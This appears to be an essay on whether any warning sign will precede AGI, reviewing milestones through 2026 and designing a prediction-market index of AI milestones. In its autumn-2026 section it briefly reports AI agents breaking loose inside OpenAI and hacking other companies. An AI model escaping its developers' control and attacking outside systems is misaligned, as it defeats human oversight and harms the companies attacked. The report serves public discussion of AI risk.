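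He gave chess as an example. Some people had thought that a computer would need real progress towards AGI to become world champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers mostly learned that a machine can play superb chess with techniques that work for little else.

Go was a less clear case. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best human players in 2016, and Yudkowsky was impressed because its methods looked fairly general. One reader of his essay had privately listed Go among the things to expect shortly before the end, while another asked who had ever said such a thing. AI went from its first win against any professional to complete dominance in about a year, according to *The Problem*, a MIRI statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). Still, anyone could argue that Go had also turned out to be easier than people thought. Yudkowsky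 said one would have to watch a thousand Earths to know whether a victory at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI.

The selection effect should wear off, however. It is strongest for the first feat to fall. Once nearly everything on a long list has fallen, including the items that experts ranked hardest, overestimated difficulty can't be the explanation for all of them. (They might still share a flaw. If every item has an answer that a computer can check, the list may say little about work that nobody can check.)

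### Saying "later"

Leading researchers had written articles about what would persuade them that AGI was near. Yudkowsky boiled their answers down to three criteria:

- They can personally see how to build AGI with current tools.
- Their own work no longer feels difficult.
- Their AI strikes them as very smart in the ways that still seem magical, for instance in conversation.

Seeing how to build AGI is a poor warning sign because it comes right at the end, and only to a few people. Work at the frontier always feels difficult, because companies don't pay researchers to do easy things. Yudkowsky thought an AI that seems smart in conversation would already be an AGI, but he seems to have been wrong. Years later a reader remarked that ChatGPT seemed pretty smart in conversation, and asked whether it was therefore an AGI or the reader was mistaken. By most definitions ChatGPT was not an AGI,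 so this sign came early enough to be useful.

People still argue about AI from their own experience at work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond any human, by 2030. In his *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), his general manager, Max Farrens, reads out a comment from a man named Jim, who uses AI every day in what he calls a real job and isn't seeing anything like that.

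Yudkowsky argued that even a clear sign might not help, because of what he called the law of continued failure. His example was a country that uses a nine-digit number as the password for everyone's bank accounts and credit applications. He predicted that if thieves stole a hundred million of those numbers, the country would keep using them, because a country able to learn from the theft would never have set up such a system. He wrote this a month after the credit agency Equifax disclosed that hackers had taken the social security numbers of well over a hundred million Americans, and American lenders still ask for those numbers. By the same logic, people who are unconcerned about AGI when they expect it in thirty years will respond badly to news that it is five years away.

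This law is a rule of thumb, and the ozone layer is an exception. Governments let industry release the damaging chemicals for decades and then agreed on an effective treaty. Yudkowsky could answer that most of the system for regulating chemicals already worked. That answer makes the law hard to test, because any institution that recovers can be called mostly competent in hindsight.

Yudkowsky ended by imagining that everyone on Earth agreed on a 50% chance of AGI and on the right response, which he called policy P. He added that P would no longer be neglected by then, so anyone who had waited for such agreement would be sadly late.

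This test of whether someone's hesitation is really about dates works for something like technical research, which one person can usefully do alone. It works badly for a pause or a treaty, because imagining that everyone agrees makes P much more likely to succeed as well as less embarrassing. A company that stops alone may only hand its lead to a competitor, so its reluctance can be sincere, and making everyone less embarrassed would not remove it.

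### Four milestones since 2017

About a year remained on the panellist's forecast about Winograd schemas when the essay appeared. It seems to have held, but not for long, since several programs passed 90% in 2019. The public never noticed and governments had no reason to. Researchers mostly concluded that the test measured less than they had hoped, because a program trained on enormous amounts of text could pick the right noun without the common sense that the test's designer had in mind. They wrote harder tests. (The dishwasher has lasted better. In late November 2026 one forecaster was still predicting, for 2027, that AI would get robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.)

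Fluent conversation drew much more attention. Yudkowsky had imagined sceptics pointing out, shortly before AGI, that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year heads of government were discussing AI risk. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development, but the companies never paused. The three most cited living AI scientists signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Legislators drafted bills, and 28 countries signed a declaration at a British summit acknowledging AI's potential for catastrophic harm. Then, according to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, the introduction to an interview with MIRI's Nate Soares, people moved on and began using AI for tasks such as planning their children's birthday parties.

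Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from across the academic disciplines. Phan and colleagues presented it in January 2025 as a final test of its kind, when the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. That model used tools, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the rise is very large either way. Phan and colleagues had warned from the start that a high score would not by itself indicate AGI, which gave people a reason to discount one. The rapid rise in scores seems to have alarmed hardly anyone outside the field. The exam's makers have since issued a refined version.

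The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was for most of the time since then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson reacted to this and other recent proofs with "HOLY SHIT", repeated four times. Mowshowitz introduced the proof with "Oh, and also", after the news that President Trump had stepped in to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

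The US government responded within weeks to more specific advances, in cryptography and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #197* that three US government bodies issued a joint statement on these advances at the start of December. Together with eight technology companies, they urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The agencies could tell people what to do because replacement encryption already existed, whereas nobody had a comparable instruction ready for when an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

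### A false start in April 2022

Someone did once try to pull the alarm. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky had announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", as Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Over the next few days Google presented PaLM, an unusually capable language model for its time, and researchers showed language models directing robots. A LessWrong user with the pseudonym Not Relevant responded with *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI safety.)

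Not Relevant estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years, and wanted the movement to switch to lobbying AI experts for limits on computing power. In the post, Not Relevant also asked who would pull the alarm in practice, suggested the funder Holden Karnofsky, and offered $1,000 for any new flaw in the argument.

The replies were sympathetic but mostly opposed. One commenter, who spent time around the movement's leaders, pointed out that there was no plan and feared they would use up their credibility and achieve nothing. Another expected governments to rush out badly aimed bans to look busy. Commenters also disagreed about whether the cluster of research announcements was a warning sign, because announcements tend to cluster before big conferences. However, nobody could find a deadline that clearly explained this cluster.

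On 10 April Not Relevant retracted the call as "rash and ill-conceived". Not Relevant still stood by the probability of roughly human-level AI, but no longer thought an alarm would produce a concerted effort. A year later one reader judged that the sentiment had been entirely warranted, even if the plan wouldn't have helped. The window of three to seven years opened in April 2025 and closes in April 2029, and events since then have made the estimate look fairly sensible. The alarm failed anyway, because hardly anyone had agreed beforehand to listen for it or knew what to do when it came.

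### The autumn of 2026

The next surge of concern was far larger and followed real incidents. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August it emerged that the affair was much worse than the first announcements had implied. These warning shots made the risk feel real to some people when argument had not. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes finding Yudkowsky's case intellectually convincing in 2022, but not feeling that it was real and doing little about it.

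Early in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI would probably be improving itself within a few years and that no one was prepared (summarised in Mowshowitz 2026, *An Alien Mind*). On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. More than a hundred million people read his post within a day, according to Goertzel (2026) in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, added that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%.

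Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. Lambert compares those warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which had since been dried by the summer's incidents and AI's results in mathematics. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, sees a media campaign by a network that Coxon already belonged to. Lambert acknowledges that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal*, but doubts that anyone involved expected it to spread so widely.

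Politicians and executives reacted within the week. Mehlman (2026), in *Six-Chart Sunday*, describes bipartisan demands for action in Washington. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a call to slow development of the most advanced models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it.

This looks much like an alarm. It also fits the idea that people had been hiding their worries from one another. In October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned, a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults found that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) sets that figure beside the public's continued fondness for chatbots. Of the respondents who had used one, 85% found it at least somewhat helpful. Coxon may have told the public little that it didn't already believe, but people could now see everyone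 else reading the same thing.

But it came with no instructions. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune, in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, that Coxon never said what people were supposed to do. Others rejected the subject altogether. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry itself had imposed. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who contributed to the recent work on how people recognise common knowledge, argued publicly that AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's writing on the subject dishonourable.

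Specialists disagree too, though about a narrower range of dates than before. At the end of November, Patel (2026) brought together Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave over 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who helped invent the training method based on human preferences, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, and wants a pause. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological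 weapons seriously.

Erdil is no ally of Yudkowsky's. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote a long reply to critics who say their work will destroy the world. Yet Erdil and Kokotajlo, two prominent opponents in the debate about timing, agreed that 20% and 50% aren't hugely different for practical purposes, and that civilisation needs a sensible plan on either figure. An alarm requires people to accept that the probability is high enough to act on, even if they disagree about what it is. Erdil and Kokotajlo seem to accept that it is high enough while still disagreeing about timing.

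The wider public may want something else from a plan. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) discusses a poll of about 2,000 Americans, who did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. People who fear permanent unemployment can support different laws from people who fear extinction, even if both groups are alarmed.

### How the prediction has held up

AI has mastered chess, Go, Winograd schemas, conversation and expert examinations, and has solved the Riemann hypothesis. After each of these milestones, informed people could still argue about how close AGI was, as Yudkowsky expected. He also expected that near the end even sober sceptics might suggest a date only fifteen years away, and Erdil's median is fourteen years away. He also foresaw complaints that talk of catastrophe distracts from respectable concerns, although his example of such a concern was biased loan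 software.

Yudkowsky was wrong about who would scorn the fear of extinction. He pictured the heads of major AI groups writing articles calling it folly, but in 2026 the heads of several leading companies were calling for a slowdown, and much of the scorn came from outside the AI companies. He also said that any general panic would be set off by something like a Hollywood film, would have nothing to do with the real state of the technology, and would focus on fairly trivial dangers. The panic of September 2026 was partly luck, but it came after AI agents had hacked companies, and it was about extinction.

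His largest mistake was to write that there would never be a time before the end when people could see that it was acceptable to call AGI imminent, without fear of looking stupid or frightened. OpenAI's chief scientist and many politicians now say that it is. Some ridicule remains, but it isn't what stops a government or a company from acting.

The strict form of Yudkowsky's prediction is almost impossible to refute, because he ruled out any sign "that everyone knows and agrees on" and a few loud dissenters are enough to prevent such agreement. If Grace is right about real fire alarms, they would fail the same standard. A more useful question is whether enough people with power act in time, and events so far give his pessimism more support on that question. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November, about two months after their chief executives backed a slowdown. Amodei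 has since published a second essay, which proposes AI legislation and describes steps that Anthropic is taking by itself.

Yudkowsky's advice has changed more than his view of the danger. In 2017 he wanted individuals to start research without waiting for permission. In its statement of August 2025, MIRI was still unsure about timing. It would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be only moderately surprised if it took another two decades. But it was firm that only an aggressive policy response could avoid catastrophe. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that he would call the book he wrote with Soares a success if it contributed to an effective international treaty shutting AI down. Anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death" (quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*). In September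 2026, on the book's first anniversary, he and his co-authors gave away a thousand copies and asked for everyone's help. A shutdown treaty would only work if each government could count on the others to comply, so Yudkowsky is now campaigning for the kind of common knowledge he once told people not to wait for.

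## How an index of milestone markets would work

Within a few years of Yudkowsky's essay, people had begun using it as a specification to sketch the alarm he said did not exist. Their designs have very little in common, and anyone who wants an index of markets with a threshold has to borrow from several.

### Early versions

An early suggestion on LessWrong listed fire alarms among the things that prediction systems could provide, though only within the small community of researchers who work on catastrophic risks. The model was the futures market, where the price of next year's rice helps thousands of farmers and merchants decide how much to store without meeting. The same writer wanted to survey important organisations about once a year and have people forecast the answers. Forecasters could then check their predictions against the next survey instead of waiting for AGI.

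In 2023 another LessWrong user proposed an alarm for the general public. It had to detect that AGI was near, get people's attention, and be simple enough to take in at once, preferably as a single number. The proposal mentioned ARC Evals, now called METR, which was already testing whether AI models were becoming dangerous. But its work was for AI companies, and hardly anyone else heard about it.

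The template for the siren was the Doomsday Clock. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published the clock since 1947. Its experts move the hands to show how close they think the world is to catastrophe, and journalists still report the time. The clock is a much worse model for the detector. Nobody can check whether "ninety seconds to midnight" was right, because the seconds don't correspond to a probability. The experts also move the hands about once a year at most. The clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which ended before the Bulletin could react. An index of forecasts can change within the hour, and people can later score the forecasts behind it.

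The 2023 proposal called for an expected date, and its author thought that any definition of AGI's arrival longer than one sentence was wrong. A short definition is good for publicity, but traders exploit whatever it leaves open, which is why Kalshi's rules on AGI and the Metaculus criteria are long. A workable index probably needs both a simple headline number and detailed rules.

Aaronson, in *AI safety*, objected to the open letter that called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, partly because "more powerful than" had no clear meaning. Instead, he most wanted a clear statement of fire alarms or red lines and the response to each.

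The arithmetic for such an index comes from policy analysts, who break a vague question into many precise ones. By 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was combining crowd forecasts into indices of this kind. The forecasting company Cultivate Labs splits a big question into drivers, then sub-drivers, and finally "signals", which are questions that people can forecast. When Metaculus launched the most developed index so far, Hickman (2025) acknowledged in *Announcing Indexes* that it drew heavily on this method.

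### The Metaculus method

Molly Hickman's starting point was that the most important questions resist precise definition. Nobody can write resolution criteria for "Will we be ready for AGI when it arrives?", but people can forecast narrower events that bear on it. Metaculus built its first index, on readiness for AGI in 2030, in five steps:

1. At a workshop in November 2024, at a conference called The Curve, participants assumed that AGI would arrive in 2030. Each named three questions to ask an oracle about the world just before then.
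2. The group made the questions precise and argued over them. A question with an obvious answer would waste the oracle's time, and so would two questions that tend to have the same answer. Eight survived.
3. Each participant distributed ten points among the questions, and the points determined the weights.
4. Each question received a sign, which is positive if a Yes is good news for readiness and negative if it is bad news.
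5. Metaculus takes the community's current forecast on each question and computes a weighted average, on a scale from −100 to 100.

Hickman gives no formula, but a simple one fits her description. If *p* is the probability of Yes, a question with a positive sign scores 100 × (2*p* − 1). The score is −100 when No is certain, 0 at even odds and 100 when Yes is certain. For a question with a negative sign, the score is multiplied by −1.

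Two of the eight questions tied for the most points at the workshop. One was about legislation that would make AI companies comply with their own safety policies, undergo outside audits and be transparent. The other was about a public list of AI safety incidents. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025) showed a 50% chance of such a list, which scores 0.

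The index also includes Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier*. In June 2026 forecasters gave an 11% chance that every leading laboratory would be working with a rival on safety at the start of 2030, which scores −78. Sandman's (2025) *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* has a negative sign. The forecast chance that some company will skip outside testing for dangerous capabilities rose from 60% in October 2025 to 75% in June 2026, so the score fell from −20 to −50. If the index consisted of only these three questions, weighted equally, it would stand at about −43.

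One question that seems to belong to the same set differs because its answer is a percentage. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025) is about how many specialists will think that methods for giving AI the intended goals are good enough. The median forecast was about 30% in March 2025 and about 20% in June 2026. Someone has to decide how to convert such a percentage into a score, including whether 50% would count as neutral or alarming. Like the old LessWrong idea, the question has the advantage that a survey can settle it without anyone having to prove that the methods work.

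Metaculus promised to add a question to its *AGI Readiness Index* about a global treaty for distributing AI's benefits. In July 2026 it still listed the index with eight questions. It also listed a 21-question index on how quickly society adopts AI and a 40-question index on threats to American democracy. Hickman had also announced indexes on China's AI capabilities and on AI for the public good, but neither was listed under those names.

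### Readiness is not arrival

The readiness index would make a poor fire alarm because it rises when forecasters think the world will be better prepared. A reading near 100 could occur whether AGI was one year away or thirty. The index might even rise after AI did something frightening, since a bad enough scare could lead to laws, audits and a list of incidents.

A low reading is ambiguous too. The workshop participants chose the questions assuming that AGI would arrive in 2030, but forecasters predict what the world will be like in 2030 without that assumption. If forecasters came to think AGI was decades away, they would expect governments to do less and the index would fall, even though governments might prepare quickly if AGI were close. Metaculus could ask what will happen if AGI arrives in 2030, but it would have to void those forecasts if AGI arrived at any other time.

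An index for Yudkowsky's purpose needs questions about AI's capabilities. Many of the forecasts already exist. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects predictions from Metaculus and Manifold on one public page, without combining them. A designer would have to leave out the many that aren't about capabilities. In June 2026, for example, one of the entries nearest in date was whether Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisement would be AI-generated.

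### Finding informative milestones

A good milestone is one whose outcome would change people's minds about AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2032 and considers two milestones for 2028.

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of AGI at 40%. The first milestone is 50% likely. If AI reaches it, the forecaster will raise the estimate to 60%, and otherwise will lower it to 20%, so the estimate moves by 20 percentage points either way. The second milestone is 95% likely. Reaching it would raise the estimate only to 42%, while missing it would cut the estimate to 2%. The average movement is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 38, or 3.8 points. By this simple measure the first milestone is about five times as informative, even though missing the second would move the estimate more.

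McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a more formal version of this idea in *Conditional Trees* (2024). They had experts draw up networks of linked questions, each measurably informative about a larger one, and tried the method on the debate over AI risk. These questions were nine times as informative as questions from forecasting platforms. Hickman, a co-author, chose a quicker method for Metaculus so that people creating an index would not have to estimate how each answer would change their view of the main question. They can base the weights on the value of information or make them entirely "vibes-based".

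Intuition is good enough for starting a discussion, which is what Hickman hoped to do. She wrote that an index nobody objected to would be a poor one. But intuition looks too weak a basis for an alarm that is supposed to prompt governments to act.

Very improbable events are also rarely worth including. AABoyles (2020) asked in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* whether a major AI company would promise by 2025 to share extreme profits from AI. Forecasters put the chance at 1%, and no company made the promise. In October 2025 they gave a 0.5% chance to any global mechanism for distributing AI's benefits by 2030. A component like that will stay at the bottom of its range for years and lower the whole index by a constant amount.

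### A worked index of arrival

The table shows an invented index with five milestones. Each contract pays $1 if AI reaches the milestone by the end of 2030. The last two columns give prices before and after a surprising advance.

| Milestone | Weight | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finishes a six-month software project from a written brief | 0.30 | 60¢ | 80¢ |
| AI invents a training method that beats the best human one of that year | 0.25 | 40¢ | 70¢ |
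| AI runs a small company at a profit for a year with no human decisions | 0.20 | 30¢ | 50¢ |
| A robot does a day's housework in a home it has never been in | 0.15 | 20¢ | 30¢ |
| Employers can't tell AI from human remote staff over six months | 0.10 | 10¢ | 20¢ |

The index is the sum of each price multiplied by its weight. It is 18 + 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 38 before the surprise and 24 + 17.5 + 10 + 4.5 + 2 = 58 afterwards. All the components are events that would bring AGI closer, so this index needs no negative weights and runs from 0 to 100.

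If the prices are accurate probabilities, the index is the expected share of the milestones, counted by weight, that AI will reach by the end of 2030. An index of 38 means that the expected share is 38%. This holds however the milestones are related, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

An index of 38 does not mean a 38% chance of AGI, because AGI is not part of the formula. It's quite possible for AI to reach all five milestones and still lack something important, or for someone to build an AGI and never test it on housework.

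The 38% is also not the chance of reaching all the milestones together. Suppose an index tracks two events, each with a 50% chance and half the weight, so that the index is 50. If the events are heads and tails on one coin toss, they can never both happen. If they are heads on two separate tosses, both happen 25% of the time. If each event happens exactly when the other does, both happen 50% of the time. The index is 50 in every case, but the chance of both events happening can be anything from 0 to 50%.

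The chance of reaching all five milestones can't exceed the lowest price, so it was at most 10% before the surprise and at most 20% after it. If the milestones were independent, the chance would have risen from 0.14% to 1.7%. They are surely not independent, because a system that can do the last job could probably do several of the others, but the five prices don't show how strongly the milestones are linked.

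An index of 50 could mean that AI will almost certainly reach half the milestones and then stall, or that it is equally likely to reach all the remaining milestones or none of them. The second situation is far more frightening, and I would be surprised if a sensible alarm threshold ignored the difference. An exchange could distinguish the two with one extra contract that pays if AI reaches at least four of the five milestones.

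### Who sets the weights

The surprise raised the example index above 50, which someone might have chosen as the threshold. If the same five weights had been reversed, with 0.30 on remote staff and 0.10 on software, the same prices would have moved the index from 26 to 42. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide whether the alarm rings, and people will fight over the weights once anything depends on the alarm.

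Weighting every question equally avoids disputes over the weights, but people can still disagree about which questions to include. Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* is the unweighted average of the probabilities on 39 questions chosen by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists. One reader complained that the group had left out anything that would flatter the current administration or embarrass the previous one. Metaculus defended the group's record but promised to reconsider the label "nonpartisan".

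Scott Alexander examined this problem in *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*. One of the questions is about government departments changing policy in return for bribes, and its criteria mention cryptocurrency payments. Alexander noted that only one party had so far used this form of corruption. Leaving it out would have biased the question towards the other party, but nobody can prove that the authors searched equally hard for both parties' methods. Researchers would also disagree about what to include in an AI index. One who thinks intelligence needs a body will want several robotics milestones, while one who expects software to improve itself will want none.

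Alexander also distrusted the index's history before 2025, which Metaculus filled in by checking which of its new questions would have resolved Yes in earlier years. People writing questions may find it dull to include things that have already happened, which would make the past look calmer than it was. This would be a serious problem for an AI index, because its designers would naturally choose feats that AI has not yet managed, all of which would score zero for every past year, however fast AI was advancing.

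Some designers set the weights partly from market data. *Mathematical Formulas & Methodology* documents a calculator for indexes of market prices that weights each question by the product of three factors. The first is the user's own rating of the question's importance. The second rises slowly with the money in the market, so with the default settings a market holding $5 million gets only about five times the weight of one holding $9,000. The third halves the weight for every 60 days until the market resolves.

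The last factor would ruin an index of AGI milestones, because a contract four years from resolution would get about a ten-millionth of the weight of one that resolves in two months. Weighting by money is more reasonable, since markets with little money in them are less reliable, but it lets the index move when no forecast has changed. Suppose two markets stand at 20 and 60 cents with equal weights, giving an index of 40. If enough money enters the second market to give it three quarters of the weight, the index rises to 50 even though neither price has changed.

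### Deadlines and retired milestones

A contract with a fixed deadline loses value as time runs out. Suppose a milestone has a 40% chance of happening within four years, with the same risk at every moment until it happens. If two years pass without it, the chance of reaching it in the remaining two is about 23%. The price drops by 17 cents, although AI is as likely as before to reach the milestone tomorrow. An index of such contracts would drift downwards in quiet periods, which could easily give the public false reassurance.

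A rolling deadline solves this by always covering, say, the next three years. Exchanges don't need to launch a new contract every day, because the index can estimate the price from contracts with fixed expiry dates. In mid-2027, the deadline would be mid-2030, halfway between contracts that expire at the end of 2029 and the end of 2030. If those cost 30 and 40 cents, the index can use 35. But every milestone then needs several contracts, and traders in these markets barely supply enough money for one. The democracy index compromises by using the same questions for successive two-year periods.

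Milestones that AI has already reached create a different problem. If AI finishes the software project in the example, that contract goes to $1 and the index rises from 58 to 64. From then on, 30 of the 64 points are fixed and provide no new information. Eventually the easy milestones would take up most of the scale and leave little room for the ones that matter most.

Replacing a milestone that AI has reached with a harder one would lower the index. If the new contract costs 10 cents, the index falls from 64 to 37 on the day that AI achieved something important. Stock market indices rescale when one company replaces another, so that the swap doesn't move the number. Here, that would mean multiplying the index by 64/37, which would let it climb as high as 173. It would no longer be an expected share of anything, and a threshold of 80 agreed years earlier would mean something else. It may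 be cleaner to leave each edition of the index unchanged until its last contract expires, and to start a new edition alongside it with its own thresholds.

Alexander wanted the democracy index to have a policy on adding questions. He thought the index would become more trustworthy with age if its questions stayed the same, because partisans in 2035 couldn't have tailored questions written in 2025. Keeping the same questions is harder to defend in AI, where a list from 2025 might already be mostly obsolete.

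### Settling the questions

Exchanges decide whether an event has happened in different ways. As Astral Codex Ten explains, a staff member decides at Kalshi. Polymarket relies on votes by holders of a cryptocurrency, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their holdings to the winners. Voters therefore try to side with the majority, which usually means voting for the truth.

Usually this works, but three of the exceptions would worry anyone designing an AI index. Traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, then argued at length over whether the jacket he wore counted as a suit. A respected institute's map of the war in Ukraine briefly showed a Russian capture that had not happened. Polymarket resolved the question about the capture to Yes, and the institute later said the edit was unapproved. The head of the cryptocurrency exchange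 Coinbase ended a call with investors by reading out five words because people had bet on whether anyone would say them.

Each case has a likely counterpart in AI. People could argue for months about whether a system ran a company with "no human decisions". An employee could alter the results table that a contract depends on. A chief executive could settle Kalshi's question about an AGI announcement by choosing one phrase over another.

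Alexander points out that the two exchanges resolve thousands of markets a month and that a few failures should be expected. That is a fair defence of the exchanges, but an index of five milestones has too few markets to average out such errors. A wrong decision on the software milestone would shift the example index by up to 30 points. With 39 equally weighted questions, one wrong decision would shift it by less than three points, which is a good reason to use many milestones.

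Question writers can also plan for cases they haven't foreseen. The RAND Forecasting Initiative included a clause in its question on American AI legislation under which its own team would settle unclear cases according to the spirit of the question. This guards against absurd technicalities, but it means forecasters must predict the team's decisions as well as the law. A designer might also add a side market for each milestone on whether the first system to meet the criteria will turn out to be much less general than the question writers intended.

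### Developers who aim at the target

AI companies can influence the milestones more directly than anyone else. They may train a model specifically for a famous test, and test questions can end up in its training data by accident. The model then reaches the milestone without the broader ability it was supposed to indicate. This is hard to avoid, because a clear pass mark makes a milestone easy to resolve but also easy to train for.

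Secret test questions, independent examiners and milestones that consist of useful work all help prevent cheating. A company that trains an AI to run small businesses at a profit has not really cheated, since the ability is valuable in itself. Using several different tests for each ability would also make progress harder to fake. A company might also have reasons to stay just short of a milestone if reaching it would bring restrictions.

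### A basket of AI shares

One suggestion is a much simpler index that needs no milestones. It compares the share prices of large AI companies, such as Nvidia, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, with those of the rest of the Nasdaq-100, an index of big companies on an American exchange. If the AI shares rise by 30% while the others rise by 10%, the AI shares have gained about 18% relative to the others (1.30/1.10 ≈ 1.18). The comparison removes most of the effect of a general boom or slump.

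Such a basket has several advantages over milestone markets. People trade these shares so heavily that a prankster can't move the price with a few thousand dollars. The basket has no criteria to interpret and no deadlines to renew. Investors also take account of signs too vague for a contract, such as a rumour about a training run or a customer's enthusiasm. Price records go back decades, so nobody needs to reconstruct earlier values.

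But shareholders care about profits, which don't always track AI's capabilities. If five rivals all come close to AGI and compete on price, their customers may get most of the benefit. Nvidia can gain from a shortage of chips even when AI has not improved, and Meta's share price depends heavily on advertising. The basket can also miss important companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded when they became leading developers, although Microsoft and Alphabet owned stakes in them.

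The basket would also be hard to use as an alarm. A rise of 18% doesn't correspond to any probability or date, so a committee would have no obvious place to set a threshold. Worse, the shares could fall as the danger grew. If governments became alarmed enough to halt the training of the most powerful models, investors would expect lower profits, and the basket would drop when an alarm was most needed.

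## Whether prices would rise before AGI arrives

Suppose the contracts are clear, the weights are sensible, and the traders are rational and well funded, so every price is an accurate probability. The index might still give no warning, because an accurate probability can stay flat right up to the event.

### The twenty-sided die

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay explained this with a twenty-sided die. Someone rolls it until it shows a 1, which takes twenty rolls on average. Each roll is independent, so after any number of failures the average wait is still twenty more rolls. Just before the 1 comes up, the person expects to need twenty more rolls but needs only one. The reader argued that people can predict this mistake and still can't avoid it.

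In a market on whether a 1 will come up within the next three rolls, the right price is 14.3 cents, because the chance of three failures in a row is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%. The price is the same before every roll, including the one that comes up 1. It is perfectly calibrated, which means a 1 follows within three rolls on 14.3% of the occasions when the market gives that probability. But an alarm set to ring at 50 cents would never ring, and one set at 10 cents would ring from the start.

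The hazard rate of an event is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. The die's hazard rate is always 5% per roll, while an old car's hazard rate of breaking down rises with every year of wear. If AGI depends on a single insight that could occur to someone on any day, its hazard rate may be as flat as the die's, and accurate prices would give no warning. An index can help only if the hazard rate rises well before AGI arrives and traders can tell.

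### Why an efficient price has no predictable trend

Suppose a contract on AGI by 2030 costs 40 cents, and everyone knows that it will cost 60 cents next month. Traders would buy it now, pushing the price towards 60 cents immediately. In an efficient market, ignoring fees and interest, today's price therefore equals the average of next month's possible prices, so nobody can expect it to rise on average. For example, the 40-cent contract might have a 25% chance of rising to 70 cents and a 75% chance of falling to 30, since 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30 = 40.

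The price of a contract with a fixed deadline therefore cannot make a long, foreseeable climb towards AGI. Such contracts do lose value in quiet periods, which is consistent with the rule. In a market on whether a twenty-sided die will land on 1 within twenty rolls, each roll brings a small chance of a large jump to $1 and a large chance of a small fall, so the expected change in price is zero. If the 1 comes up only on the twentieth roll, the price will have fallen from 64 cents to 5 cents just before that roll.

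This rule does not apply to an index with a rolling deadline. The chance of AGI "within the next year" covers a different period each time the index is updated, so nobody can buy it today and sell the same thing later. The index can therefore rise predictably without offering anyone an easy profit.

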